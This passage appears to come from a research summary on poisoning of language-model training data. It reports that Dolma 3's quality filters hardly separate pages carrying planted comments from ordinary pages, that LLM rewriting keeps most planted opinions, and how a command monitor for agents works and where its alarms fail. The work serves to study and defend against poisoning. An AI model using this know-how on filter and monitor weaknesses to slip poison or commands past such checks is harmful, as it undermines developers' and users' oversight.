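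Current practice is best documented in open projects such as the Dolma 3 training set. Graf and colleagues tested its filters, which screen pages by web address, length, repetition, language and estimated quality but do not look for poison. After text extraction, the filters kept 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with ordinary ones, so they hardly distinguish the two. They still help when the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training set, because they remove about 17 of every 18 poisoned pages. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the team's tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted opinions.

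Because some poison will get through, Hu and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and limiting what it can access. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that screens every command with a fast classifier and sends the most suspicious ones to a slower language model for review. The review cut false alarms roughly ninefold, to 1.73% of legitimate commands, and the monitor caught every malicious command in the test. But those malicious commands all carried the same payload and made up a large part of the test data. In ordinary use, where malicious commands are rare, almost all the monitor's alarms would again be false, and blocking a legitimate command harms a user more than losing a web page harms a developer.
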